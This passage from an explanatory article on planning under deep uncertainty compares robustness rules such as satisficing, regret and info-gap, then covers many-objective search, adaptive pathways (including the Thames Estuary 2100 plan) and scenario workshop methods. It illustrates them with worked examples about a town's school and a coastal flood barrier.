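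These percentages may understate how much the choice of rule matters, because they measure agreement on pairs of plans, while a council builds only one plan. In the town's table, the average and regret both rank A and C above B, so they agree on two of the three pairs, yet they select different plans. Eleven plans make 55 pairs, so 98% agreement on the Waas leaves one disputed pair, which could be the top two plans. The comparison also omits the satisficing share, which RDM relies on.

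Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015) included satisficing rules in their study of water utilities in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina, *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* They found that different definitions of robustness led to substantially different plans. According to Reed and Herman's 2016 slides, *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*, the utilities wanted reliability above 99%, water restrictions in fewer than 20% of years, and a limit on financial losses in the worst 1% of cases. Of the rules the researchers compared, only a satisficing rule covering several requirements at once selected a plan that met all of these.

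That result is partly built in, because a rule that counts how often a plan meets a set of requirements will tend to favor plans that meet them. But it does show that the other rules can favor a plan that doesn't meet the requirements of the people who asked for it. The slides also report that growth in demand affected success more than rainfall and river flow did. An analyst who varied only the climate would have missed the main cause of failure, whichever rule they then used to choose a plan.

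McPhail and colleagues advise planners to match the rule to the decision. A city that must not run out of water has a minimum standard to meet, so a satisficing rule suits it. If its main worry is paying for a desalination plant it never needs, it should look at regret over cost. The more serious the consequences of failure, the more weight planners should give to bad futures. This advice is sensible for a planner with one main worry, but a water company may worry most about shortages while its customers worry most about bills, and they would then choose different rules.

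Planners can also apply several rules and compare the results. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, recommend this after comparing five rules on a policy for making Europe's energy system more sustainable. They also advise reporting a plan's average and the spread of its results separately, because rules that combine the two can give a plan a lower score when its results improve. Suppose plan C scored 16 in the boom instead of 10, with nothing else changed. Its average divided by its standard deviation (a common measure of spread) would fall from 2.6 to 1.5.

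According to Kwakkel and Haasnoot, RDM analysts use a satisficing rule to look for a plan's failures and a regret rule to compare the leading plans at the end. In the town's table, the satisficing rule favours plan A and the regret rule favours plan C. Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues (2023) report in *Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin* that, for real policies too, the one judged most robust can vary with the rule.

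### Hidden probabilities

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) assess whether people who use RDM should follow a norm of "robust satisficing", which means preferring plans that do acceptably well across many futures. One objection to such a norm is that it relies on unstated probabilities. If a plan meets the standard in 75% of the sampled futures, its probability of success is 75% for anyone who thinks those futures are equally likely. An analyst who declines to give probabilities but ranks plans by this percentage seems to assume that the futures are equally likely without defending that assumption.

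When futures are weighted equally, the ranking of plans depends on how the planners divide up the list of futures. Suppose they replace the housing slump with three versions of it, caused by high interest rates, a factory closure and a builders' strike, and each plan scores the same in all three as it did in the original slump. Nothing about the town has changed, but plan A's average drops from 6.75 to 4.83, which moves it from first place to last, behind plan C at 5.33 and plan B at 5.

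Random sampling has a similar problem, even when everyone agrees on the range. Suppose planners sample house building evenly between 10 and 120 houses a year. About 45% of their futures will have fewer than 60 houses a year. A colleague might describe the same uncertainty as the time builders need to finish an estate of 600 houses, from 5 to 60 years. If the colleague samples the years evenly, 91% of the futures will have fewer than 60 houses a year. The difference comes only from which quantity they sampled, since neither claimed to know anything about the housing market.

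The worst-case and regret rules avoid this difficulty because including the slump three times does not change a plan's worst result or largest regret. But these rules depend on the most extreme futures in the sample, so a planner can change the ranking by adding a single future that is bad enough.

Defenders of counting reply that they use the share only to compare plans over the same set of futures. Sometimes no choice of probabilities could reverse the plans' order. With a standard of 6, plan C passes only in the boom, where plan A also passes, so C cannot be more likely than A to meet the standard.

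Where the weights do matter, an analyst can calculate how much. *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a set of course notes, describes equal weights as a common assumption that analysts can replace. Suppose the council gives the slump a probability *p* and divides the rest equally among the other three futures. Plan A then has the highest average if *p* is below 40%, plan C if it is between 40% and 62.5%, and plan B if it is above 62.5%. The councillors need only agree on which of these ranges *p* falls in, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

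This is a good defence of studies that do the calculation, as RDM analysts are supposed to when they bring in probabilities at the end, but not of studies that report only the share of futures in which each plan succeeds and recommend the plan with the highest share. Choosing a plan that way treats every future as equally likely, and readers cannot tell how much the recommendation depends on that assumption.

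### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, of the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap analysis, which measures robustness without counting futures. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) lists what the analysis needs: a model of the system, a performance requirement, and a model of the uncertainty. The model of the uncertainty is a set of ever wider ranges around a best estimate. If the town's best estimate is 60 new houses a year, the ranges might be 59 to 61, then 50 to 70, then 30 to 90, and so on. The analyst widens the range until it includes a value at which the plan fails the performance requirement.

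Let *U*(*α*) be the set of values within a distance *α* of the estimate. The robustness of plan *x* is the largest *α* for which *f*(*x*, *u*) ≥ *c* for every *u* in *U*(*α*).

Suppose the fourteen-classroom school scores 9 if house building matches the estimate, and loses a point for every 6 houses a year below it. The ten-classroom school scores 7.5 and loses a point for every 20 houses. Building more houses than estimated lowers neither score. If the standard is 6, the large school still meets it with a shortfall of up to 18 houses a year, and the small one with a shortfall of up to 30.

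Ben-Haim (2020), in *Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, compares this approach with optimising, in which the planner chooses the plan that would do best if the estimate were correct. An optimiser would build the large school, while a robust satisficer would build the small one because the goal is to maximise "the robustness to uncertainty of a satisfactory outcome" (*What Makes A Good Decision?*, 2011).

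As with the satisficing share, the answer depends on the standard. If the council raises the standard to 7, the large school tolerates a shortfall of 12 houses and the small one only 10, so the order reverses. A higher standard always leaves less room for error. If the council required the 9 points forecast for the large school, that plan would fail with a shortfall of just one house.

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, has called the theory "voodoo decision theory". His main objection is that it considers only futures close to the estimate. Under severe uncertainty the estimate is likely to be badly wrong, so how a plan performs near it may reveal little about how the plan will perform in the future that occurs. He also argues that the method is a version of Wald's worst-case rule, applied to a region around the estimate instead of to everything that could happen.

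A third school design shows how this can mislead. Suppose the state pays a grant to schools in towns that build fewer than 45 houses a year. A school designed around the grant meets the standard below 45 houses and above 50, but not in between. It succeeds across about 96% of the range from 0 to 120 houses, while the ten-classroom school succeeds across 75%. Info-gap analysis nevertheless gives the grant-funded school a robustness of 10 and the ten-classroom school 30, because the analysis stops at the first failure.

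McPhail and colleagues left info-gap out of their comparison for the same reason, judging rules of this type "not suited to dealing with deep uncertainty". They add that the method assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor. If the planners also vary births, for example, they must decide how large a fall in births to treat as the same distance from the estimate as a shortfall of 10 houses. Kwakkel and Haasnoot point out that the analyst must choose the starting point and the measure of distance, and each choice affects the result.

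Ben-Haim replies that info-gap is not a worst-case method. To find the worst case, an analyst has to know how bad conditions can get, and under severe uncertainty there may be no known limit. Info-gap analysis sets no outer limit and measures how far conditions can depart from the estimate before the plan stops being good enough. Defenders add that the estimate is still the best information available, so planners benefit from knowing how much error in it the plan can tolerate.

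The reply is persuasive when a plan's robustness is large. If a school would still work when only a tenth of the expected building took place, the planners have learned something useful even though their estimate was poor. A small value is much harder to interpret, because the plan could fail almost everywhere or only in one narrow range of conditions.

*When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (Ben-Haim, 2016) also presents "proxy theorems", which give conditions under which the more robust plan is also more likely to meet its standard. The theorems would answer much of Sniedovich's objection where those conditions hold, but planners who know little about the real probabilities will struggle to check whether they do.

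The choice of method has mattered more in some studies than in others. Kwakkel and Haasnoot describe two comparisons of info-gap with RDM in which the methods gave fairly similar results. Other researchers compared info-gap with robust optimisation, in which a computer searches for plans that do well across many futures at once. The two methods produced substantially different plans, and on a water system resembling one in Sussex, the info-gap plans were more expensive.

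### Searching for plans by computer

All these rules rank plans that somebody has already proposed. Reed and Herman warn that lists of such plans tend to favour the status quo. A council that has always built one type of school, for example, may not think of others. Many-objective search instead uses an algorithm to propose the plans.

The planners specify their objectives and the levers, such as the number of classrooms, the location and the amount of spare land. The program typically starts with random combinations of levers and runs the model to score each one on every objective. It keeps the plans that no other plan beats, creates new ones by mixing and slightly altering those, and repeats the process many times.

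The program keeps only "non-dominated" plans. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) defines a plan as non-dominated if no other plan is better on at least one objective and no worse on the others. Suppose one school costs $8 million and leaves 20 children without places, a second costs $10 million and leaves 5, and a third costs $11 million and leaves 12. The program drops the third school because the second is cheaper and leaves fewer children without places. It keeps the other two because choosing between them means deciding how much money a school place is worth.

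If the planners add walking distance as an objective and the third school has the shortest walks, it survives too. The number of surviving plans therefore tends to grow with the number of objectives. According to Osika and colleagues, five objectives can leave hundreds of plans.

The analysts then retest the surviving plans across many futures and apply one or more of the robustness rules. In the version called many-objective robust decision making, the original search uses only one or a few reference futures, which saves computing time but can discard good plans too early. If the council searched only in the building boom and its scale were the only objective, the search would keep plan A and discard B and C before anyone tested the plans in a slump.

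Another version, many-objective robust optimisation, scores every candidate plan across a set of futures during the search. This needs far more runs, since testing 10,000 candidates in 1,000 futures requires ten million runs. Planners also have to choose a robustness rule before seeing any results.

In North Carolina, each utility could set the level of risk at which it would restrict water use or buy water from its neighbours, and decide how much revenue to save or spend on insurance against drought losses. The search showed that the utilities could not get the performance they wanted from restrictions alone, their existing approach, and also needed water transfers and financial protection. Ranking their existing plans could not have shown this.

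Planners at this stage have a large set of plans and usually need to choose one. Osika and colleagues find no standard procedure for choosing, and they say the trade-offs can be overwhelming with as few as three or four objectives. Their example is the Nile, where Ethiopia's new dam has caused tension with Egypt and Sudan. A single plan there specifies monthly releases from four reservoirs over twenty years, a total of 960 decisions.

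The usual display has one vertical axis for each objective and draws each plan as a line across them. Where two lines cross between neighbouring axes, one plan is better on the first objective and the other on the second. A few dozen lines are readable, but hundreds are hard to tell apart. The user can hide every plan that misses a minimum standard, or use a program to group similar plans or find rules that separate preferred plans from the rest. Applying minimum standards is often the easiest of these methods, but someone has to choose the standards.

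Many-objective search thus postpones the dispute about values that the council started with. One councillor may still care most about cost and another about places, but both can now see that in this town the last 15 places cost $2 million. Osika and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often form their preferences only when they have to choose, which is a reason to show them the trade-offs before asking for weights. Kwakkel and Haasnoot recommend many-objective search for designing something new, such as a large reservoir, and see less need for it when planners already have a set of policies to compare.

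### Conditions and measures that interact

A town building a school usually has other projects under way too. These may include a bus route and a housing estate, and the three can affect one another. The bus route might let children reach an existing school, leaving the new one half empty, or it might make the estate attractive enough to fill both schools. *Evaluating deep uncertainty tools for complex decision problems* (2025) calls decisions complex when several uncertain conditions interact and planners have to judge how measures perform across them, including synergies, trade-offs and unintended consequences.

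The study argues that nobody had systematically assessed whether DMDU methods suit such decisions. It proposes two structural criteria and uses a simplified, invented case to check a representative set of methods against them. It then adds decision complexity to an existing classification of DMDU methods and classifies two more, so that planners can see which tools fit their problem. Because the case is invented, the evaluation examines what the methods can represent, but it doesn't show whether planners who use them make better decisions.

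If the model can run the town's school, bus route and estate together, the planners can treat each combination of options as a plan and apply any of the rules above. Even three options for each project make 27 combinations, which take 27,000 runs to test in 1,000 futures.

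## Plans that change as events unfold

In adaptive planning, planners decide in advance what evidence would trigger each later step. For the ten-classroom school with spare land, the council needs to decide when it would add the other six classrooms. If it waits until the school turns children away, those children will lack places during construction, but if it builds after the first crowded term, the new rooms may soon stand empty.

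### From a single plan to a map of routes

Dynamic Adaptive Planning, also known as Adaptive Policymaking, adds safeguards to one basic plan. The planners state their objectives, write the plan and list the ways it could fail. They act at once against likely problems and hedge against uncertain ones, perhaps by arranging for a neighbouring town to take a few extra children. For the remaining problems, they choose a signpost, which is an indicator to monitor, and a trigger, which is the value at which a prepared action begins. The town's signpost might be the number of children under five registered with local doctors. When it reaches 500, the council adds two classrooms. If evidence shows that the plan's main assumptions were wrong, the council reconsiders the whole plan.

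Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) point out in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* that this method gives little help with ordering actions, or with choosing between hedging against a problem now and monitoring it. They combined it with Adaptation Pathways, a method for working out which measures can follow which. The result, Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP), has ten steps, from describing the system and its objectives to monitoring the finished plan.

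The central idea of adaptive pathways planning is the adaptation tipping point, the condition at which a measure no longer meets its objective. Planners ask, for example, how much sea level rise a barrier can withstand, rather than how high the sea will be in 2080. When scientists revise their projections, that limit stays the same and only the estimated date of reaching it changes. Dutch researchers took this approach after a new generation of climate scenarios had forced planners to update existing plans, as Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues recount in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (2024).

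### A barrier that fails at 60 centimetres

Suppose a coastal city wants its yearly chance of flooding to stay below 1 in 1,000. Its barrier achieves this until the sea has risen 60 cm above the 2030 level, so 60 cm is the barrier's tipping point. The sea would reach that point in 2080 if it rose at a steady 12 mm a year, and in 2130 at 6 mm a year, so analysts give a range of dates. The range is wide, but Haasnoot and colleagues say such dates only need to be roughly right.

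A replacement takes 15 years to build, so the latest safe date for the decision is 2065 if the sea rises fast and 2115 if it rises slowly. Because the city does not know how fast the sea will rise, it can tie the decision to the sea level instead of a date. If the tipping point is *H*, the rate of rise is *r* and the replacement takes *L* years, the city must start when the rise reaches *H* − *r* × *L*. This is 60 − 1.2 × 15 = 42 cm at the fast rate and 51 cm at the slow rate, so a cautious city sets its trigger at 42 cm.

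| | Fast rise (12 mm a year) | Slow rise (6 mm a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier reaches its tipping point | 2080 | 2130 |
| Latest safe date for the decision | 2065 | 2115 |
| Sea reaches the 42 cm trigger | 2065 | 2100 |
| Replacement opens | 2080 | 2115 |
| Years before the city needs it | 0 | 15 |

In the slow future, the city pays for a new barrier 15 years too soon. It can reduce this waste by deciding on design and construction separately. If design and approval take five of the 15 years and construction takes ten, the city can start the design at 42 cm and wait until 48 cm to start construction. The barrier still opens on time in the fast future, and in the slow one it opens ten years early instead of 15.

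The trigger also has to allow for delays in detecting the rise. If officials check the sea level only every five years, the rise could pass 42 cm just after a check, so the city needs to add five years to the lead time, which lowers the trigger to 36 cm. The calculation protects the city only against the rates of rise it includes. If the rise sped up to 20 mm a year just as the city began work at 42 cm, the remaining 18 cm would take nine years, and the city would spend six years behind an inadequate barrier.

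### Chaining measures and ruling out dead ends

Suppose the city could also raise its river walls. The work would take five years, and the higher walls would keep the city safe with the old barrier until the sea had risen 84 cm. That would postpone replacing the barrier to 2100 in the fast future and 2170 in the slow one. The planners would then have two pathways: replace the barrier directly, or raise the walls first and replace it later.

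The city can wait until the sea reaches 54 cm to start on higher walls, but it has to choose between the pathways by 42 cm. If it has not started on a new barrier by then, it is relying on the walls. If it discovers at 54 cm that apartment blocks now stand where the higher walls would go, it has reached a dead end, with no measure it can finish in time if the sea is rising at the fast rate. It could have avoided this cheaply by reserving a strip of riverside land decades earlier. Finding such actions is one of the main reasons to draw the pathways.

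Analysts usually draw adaptation pathways like a metro map. Each measure is a coloured line that ends at its tipping point, and stations mark where planners can switch to another measure. The map can have two time axes, one for slower change and one for faster change, and a scorecard beside it lists each route's costs and side effects.

### The IJsselmeer and the Dutch Delta Programme

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method in 2013 on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies large parts of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. They compared ten ways to store more water or use less. They estimated that existing policy would be adequate for about 30 years. Raising the lake by 10 cm in spring, which needs no new structures, would work until sometime between 2050 and 2060, and raising it by 60 cm would work until sometime between 2070 and 2090. Growing crops that tolerate drought or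 salt would be enough until after 2100.

They then drew the routes that three groups might prefer: people who trust government control, people who put the environment and equity first, and people who trust markets. All three could accept more efficient water use as a first step. The largest rise in the lake would not be necessary before 2080, but the researchers suggested introducing planning rules now to keep it possible.

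These dates came from expert judgement and earlier model results, because no model of the area was fast enough to test whole pathways. They also depended on the target. The researchers wanted shortages no more than once in ten years, but newer model results suggested that their pathways would limit shortages to once in 100 years. Existing policy could meet the once-in-ten-years target for about 50 years before reaching its tipping point, not 30. Planners cannot calculate a tipping point for a vague target, and Haasnoot and colleagues note that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague.

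The Delta Programme, which covers flood safety and fresh water for the Dutch government, included the case in its guide to "adaptive delta management". It has a legal basis and long-term funding, and plans to evaluate progress every six years. Lead times can be very long; according to ClimateChangePost, the defences begun after the 1953 flood took about half a century to complete. Officials monitor changes in the climate, the economy, land and water use, and public values. Some of the programme's maps sort measures into short, medium and long term without giving tipping points. This suits planners who have little quantitative data, but it gives them no threshold to monitor.

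### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames plan is the clearest evidence that monitoring can change a long-term plan. The Environment Agency, which manages flood defences in England, published it in 2012 to protect London and the estuary. The plan assumed a sea-level rise of 90 cm by 2100 but could adapt to 2.7 m, according to the agency's five-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). That review covered ten indicators, including sea level. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* sets out a review every five years and an updated plan every ten. The agency has kept to this schedule so far, with a second review in 2021, an updated plan in 2023 and a summary of the 15-year review in August 2026.

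The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates that close against high tides and sometimes to reduce river flooding. Brand and Haigh describe a tool that projects future closures. They report that the barrier can close at most 50 times a year on average if engineers are to have enough time to maintain it. Higher walls upstream would allow the gates to stay open on more tides.

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the new deadlines:

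| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's long-term successor | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the successor in operation | 2070 | 2070 |

The upstream deadline moved because of what the agency had observed and projected. The growing number of barrier closures suggested raising the upstream defences sooner. *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade*, published by the University of Southampton in 2021, says the sea was rising faster than ever before, but the original plan had allowed for that, so *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) found no reason to change the 2070 date.

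The date for choosing a successor moved because the agency wanted more time for planning and approval before construction. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream defences from five years to between ten and fifteen. The agency therefore had to correct the lead time, *L* in the 60 cm example, as well as its estimate of sea-level rise.

Monitoring brought a deadline forward by 15 years, but this counts as a trigger changing a decision only if the word is used loosely. The agency made the change at a scheduled review, drawing on new climate models as well as closures, rather than because an indicator had reached a value that started a prepared action. So far only the date has changed, and paying for the work is a separate problem. The Institution of Engineering and Technology reported a funding gap in the plan and said the plan would cost an estimated £16 billion.

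The timetable may already be too slow. In August 2026, according to Greenwich Wire (2026), the Financial Times reported that senior Environment Agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates were closing more often than expected. IET puts the cost at £20 billion or more. The 2023 plan allows thirty years from choosing a successor to having it in operation, so meeting the officials' dates would mean choosing one between 2020 and 2030. With the twenty years that the 2012 plan allowed, the choice would fall between 2030 and 2040. Planners who watched only the sea level would have missed the problem, because the sea had risen about as expected while the barrier wore out faster than expected.

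It is also hard to know how much the pathways method contributed to this adjustment, since an ordinary plan with a review every ten years might have moved the same deadline. Haasnoot and colleagues cite an older argument that following a single plan over time cannot prove a planning method works unless a competing plan runs in parallel, which is impossible in London because it has only one estuary. The method's more distinctive contribution was probably to keep options open. The plan includes safeguarding land for future defences, and when the agency found in its review that the costs and benefits of the options for 2070 had moved closer together, it could keep all of them available.

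### New Zealand's coastal guidance

New Zealand's national guidance for coastal planning centres on DAPP and explains how councils can design early warning signals, triggers and thresholds. Researchers there also introduced officials to the method through a game, which helped persuade them to use it. However, *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (2025), which reviews ten years of the country's experience, describes a continuing "implementation gap" in which planners know the likely effects of climate change but concrete early action is still hard to achieve.

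Residents along the Hutt River saw a weakness in waiting for a trigger. Although planners had shown that they could spread flood measures over time, residents asked for an early decision that included moving people away from the river, because money was available then and might not be later. They also thought ending the uncertainty would be fairer to the people affected. Early relocation gives up the option to wait, which an economist might count as a loss, but that option is worth little if nobody has set aside the money to act later.

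In their 2024 review, Haasnoot and colleagues do not report whether a trigger has changed a decision in New Zealand or the Netherlands.

### Why planners like pathways

Planners have taken up pathways more widely than other DMDU methods, and official guidance from Denmark to Australia now includes them. One reason is the metro map, which shows a council in one picture what to do now, what can wait, and which choices would close off others. About half the case studies in the 2024 review draw their pathways, and 61% of those use the metro map. The map works best with one main objective. With several objectives, or several districts whose measures affect each other, the lines multiply and the map becomes hard to read.

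A council can also start without a computer model. Officials and residents can hold a workshop to agree on what would count as failure, list possible measures and put them in order. The council can then pay for modelling only where it might change the choice, which makes pathways much cheaper to try than a search through thousands of model runs.

Pathways also fit the way governments spend money. They separate what this year's budget must cover from what a later budget might cover, and let planners combine adaptation with maintenance. If a sluice on the IJsselmeer needs repair anyway, engineers can rebuild it for a higher lake level. On South Australia's Eyre Peninsula, officials and residents were relieved to learn that they did not have to pay for everything at once.

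The simplest versions often omit the indicators and trigger values that make a plan adaptive. Of the 238 papers Haasnoot and colleagues examined, 167 contained a case study, 18 identified indicators to monitor, and 13 set trigger values, mostly for use inside models. A map without either can still help people think about the order of measures, but a council cannot use it to decide when to act. The review also found that few pathways have been carried out in full. Three of its four authors helped to develop or spread the method, so they had little reason to understate its success.

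### Where adaptive plans break down

Some signals are too noisy to use. The number of Thames Barrier closures is a good indicator over decades, but one wet winter can distort it. Carbon Brief reports 43 closures in 2013/14 by mid-February, 38 for river flooding and five for tides. If 50 closures in a single year had been the trigger for starting work on a new barrier, rain could have come close to setting it off. Averaging over five years helps, since four years with six closures each and one with 43 average about 13, but it also delays the response to a real change. The agency's plan to stop using the barrier for smaller river floods would reduce wear and make the count easier to interpret.

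Trends in extreme events are even harder to detect. City planners care about the worst floods, but these are so rare and variable that decades of records may not show whether they are getting worse. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend gradual indicators such as sea level, population and land use, which planners can measure more reliably. But planners must then trust a model to connect these indicators to the floods.

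A clear signal helps only if someone acts on it, and the council that sets a trigger usually cannot force its successors to spend money when the sea reaches it, perhaps forty years later. The 2024 review attributes the shortage of completed pathways to planning rules that expect a fixed plan, decision makers' reluctance to leave developers uncertain, and pressure for quick profits combined with short political terms. US judges have also rejected adaptive water plans because the agencies did not specify how they would meet their legal duties. In another case the review describes, officials who had learned more about uncertainty used it to justify fixed measures, partly because they doubted that anyone could enforce later ones.

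Laws, dedicated funds and compulsory reviews like those in the Netherlands make it harder for a later government to ignore a trigger, but a parliament can repeal a law or spend a fund on something else. Reserving land or building stronger foundations now may be more dependable, because a later government would have to act deliberately to undo either.

Pathways are least useful against sudden threats. A signpost works only if it changes early enough for people to respond, as sea level does. A ship could strike the city's barrier, or a gate could jam on the night of a storm, while the sea was still far below 42 cm. Inspections might find a worn gate, but planners could not foresee the ship collision from any trend. For these dangers, the city has to pay in advance for spare parts, a second line of defence and an evacuation plan that officials have practised.

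## Scenario workshops and tabletop exercises

Planners can use the following three methods without a simulation model. Officials often practise an evacuation plan by talking through an imagined emergency in a tabletop exercise. In scenario workshops, which deal with slower changes, participants write a few stories about the coming decades and ask how a plan would fare in each. In cross-impact balance analysis, experts judge how developments affect one another, and software works out which combinations are consistent.

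### Writing four stories

Suppose the town invites twenty officials, builders, teachers and parents to a workshop about the school. They begin by listing what drives demand for school places, using a checklist to help them look beyond the obvious factors. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, suggests frameworks such as DESTEP, which covers demographic, economic, social, technological, ecological and political factors.

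The participants then rate how much each driver matters and how uncertain it is, and pick two that score high on both. Workshops often combine the two most uncertain drivers into four themes, according to Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*. If the town picks house building and births, each pairing of fast or slow building with more or fewer births becomes a story with causes and dates. In one, the main local builder goes bankrupt in 2031, young couples rent elsewhere, and by 2036 two classes have merged. Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Scenario Culture*, say each story in a good set should be plausible, consistent, relevant, challenging to the conventional view and clearly different from the others.

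Finally, the group tests the plans against the stories. Its results might look like this:

| Story | Fourteen classrooms | Ten classrooms with spare land |
|---|---|---|
| Fast building, more births | Full | Overcrowded until the town adds rooms |
| Fast building, fewer births | Well used | Well used |
| Slow building, more births | Well used | Slightly crowded |
| Slow building, fewer births | Half empty | A quarter empty |

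Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) describe a more formal version of this last step in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, using stories prepared beforehand. Each agency chose investments to assess, such as highways, rail lines and ports, and invited experts from freight companies, government and universities. Each expert read one story in advance, watched a video about it, and discussed with a small group what the region would need if the story came true.

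The experts then divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in their story, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. They voted by placing poker chips on a shared sheet, explained their votes and could change them. Afterward, the groups compared results, looking for investments that were useful in most stories and wasteful in none, and for those whose value depended on the story.

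### Checking which developments fit together

A group can easily write a story whose parts conflict. Cross-impact balance analysis checks for such conflicts. Suppose the town's experts consider house building, house prices and births, each with two possible states. They score how strongly each state promotes or hinders each state of the other factors, from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). To keep the table short, suppose that slow building, low prices and fewer births always get the same scores as their opposites with the sign reversed.

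| If this happens | Effect on fast building | Effect on high prices | Effect on more births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast building | – | −2 | +1 |
| Slow building | – | +1 | −2 |
| High prices | +1 | – | −2 |
| Low prices | −1 | – | +1 |
| More births | +2 | +1 | – |
| Fewer births | −2 | −1 | – |

For any combination of states, the software adds up the scores that each state receives from the other factors. If *z*ᵢ is the state of factor *i* in the combination, and *C*(*z*ᵢ, *l*) is the experts' score for its effect on state *l*, the total for *l* is the sum of *C*(*z*ᵢ, *l*) over all the other factors. A combination is consistent if every factor is in the state with its highest total, or in one tied for highest.

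One possible combination is fast building, high prices and more births. In the experts' scores, high prices get −2 from fast building and +1 from more births, a total of −1, so low prices get +1. This combination is inconsistent because low prices score higher than high prices. With low prices instead, fast building totals +1, low prices +1 and more births +2. Each scores higher than its opposite, so the combination is consistent.

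Three of the eight combinations are consistent. One has fast building, low prices and more births. The other two have slow building and fewer births, with either high or low prices, because the totals for high and low prices are both zero. No consistent combination pairs fast building with fewer births or slow building with more births, which casts doubt on two of the workshop's four stories.

Changing one score by a single point can change the result. If the experts had scored the effect of fewer births on high prices at −2 instead of −1, the tie would break and the high-price version would drop out. At 0, the low-price version would drop out. An inconsistent combination could still occur, because a government housing programme, which has no row in the table, could keep builders busy while births fell.

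The number of judgements grows quickly. Three factors with two states each need 24 scores. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026), a study of Germany's energy transition, used 15 factors with three states each, which takes 1,890 scores and gives more than 14 million combinations. A language model played the experts. Ross and Ross also warn that a combination can be consistent in this sense without making a coherent story. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that the basic method gives an end state but not the events that lead to it, so somebody still has to write the story.

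### Talking through an emergency

A tabletop exercise usually covers hours or days. Suppose the coastal city wants to know whether it could cope if a gate in its barrier jammed. A facilitator tells the participants that it is nine in the evening, the gate will not close, and the tide will come over the river walls at three. People from the police, the hospital, the bus company and the council explain what they would do and with what staff. Every twenty minutes or so the facilitator adds a development, known as an inject, such as a power cut in one district.

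An observer notes each point where the plan breaks down. The hospital and the care homes may be counting on the same twelve buses, or the police may expect the mayor to order the evacuation while the mayor expects the police to do it. In a closing discussion, the group turns these notes into a list of changes to the plan, each with a deadline and a person responsible.

According to Wheatcroft and colleagues, in disaster planning experts often write the scenario and present it to decision makers, who assess the effects and suggest ways to reduce them. Planners for nuclear accidents commonly work this way. Bringing in outsiders helps because planners tend to choose events they already know they can handle.

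Wheatcroft and colleagues also describe political and military games at RAND, drawing on a 1973 account. Two teams played against each other in situations set by a game manager, mainly to practise making decisions in unpredictable positions. An opposing team can make a move that the organisers never considered. Most tabletop exercises have no opposing team, so surprises have to come from the facilitator or from what participants know about their own work.

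### What a room of people can add

All these methods let people add factors that nobody had listed. A workshop group can take the resident's idea that families avoid the town because it ignores newcomers and write it into a story the same afternoon. In a model-based study, an analyst would first have to turn it into equations. In a tabletop exercise, a care-home manager might mention that the lifts stop in a power cut, which changes how long an evacuation takes. Adding a factor to a cross-impact table is slower, because a fourth two-state factor would double the number of scores from 24 to 48.

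Participants can do this only if the organisers let them. The freight experts received finished stories, so they could explain why a port would matter in one of them but could not choose different driving forces. The choice of participants also matters, because the lifts may go unmentioned if the city invites the care homes' owners but not their staff.

### Few stories, strong voices and no feedback

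Ten drivers with two states each give 1,024 combinations, but workshop participants usually write only three to five stories. Wheatcroft and colleagues report that experts often recommend this limit to avoid confusion. A two-by-two grid also leaves out the middle of each range. If the ten-classroom school has trouble only when construction is moderate and births rise sharply, the four stories may not show the problem.

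A few people can determine which stories the group writes. Ross and Ross note that dominant individuals can sway an expert panel, and that organisers rarely record dissent. The freight workshops reduced this problem by having experts vote individually and fill in anonymous questionnaires, although everyone could still see from the poker chips how the others had voted.

Facilitators also influence the results. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which showing managers, executives and postgraduate students real but one-sided views of business conditions could dramatically change how they saw the future. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested the effect of a single word by asking people in a simulated workshop for extreme values of various drivers. People asked for "plausible"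 values gave much the same answers as people asked for "probable" ones, while those asked for "surprising" values gave more extreme ones. Facilitators usually ask for plausible futures to get people to think beyond likely ones, so asking for surprising futures instead is an easy change worth trying.

A workshop also doesn't show participants whether their judgements are right. If the group wrongly believes that builders can add six classrooms in a year, the ten-classroom plan will look good in every story. Likewise, in a tabletop exercise, the facilitator decides when the buses arrive. A simulation can be wrong too, but it applies its assumptions the same way every time, and people can look them up.

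Results from scenario workshops are hard to compare. Participants in two workshops about the same school might choose different drivers and write stories that have nothing in common. The procedures also vary. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 23 distinct ways to create scenarios, few of which anyone has tested.

### Experiments on confidence and flexibility

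Phadnis and colleagues asked their freight experts for recommendations before the workshop, after they had worked through one scenario, and after they had seen all the scenarios. At a seaport, the experts said whether the agency should make each of 15 investments over the next 30 years, and how sure they were. Average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after it, though 198 of 285 individual judgements had changed.

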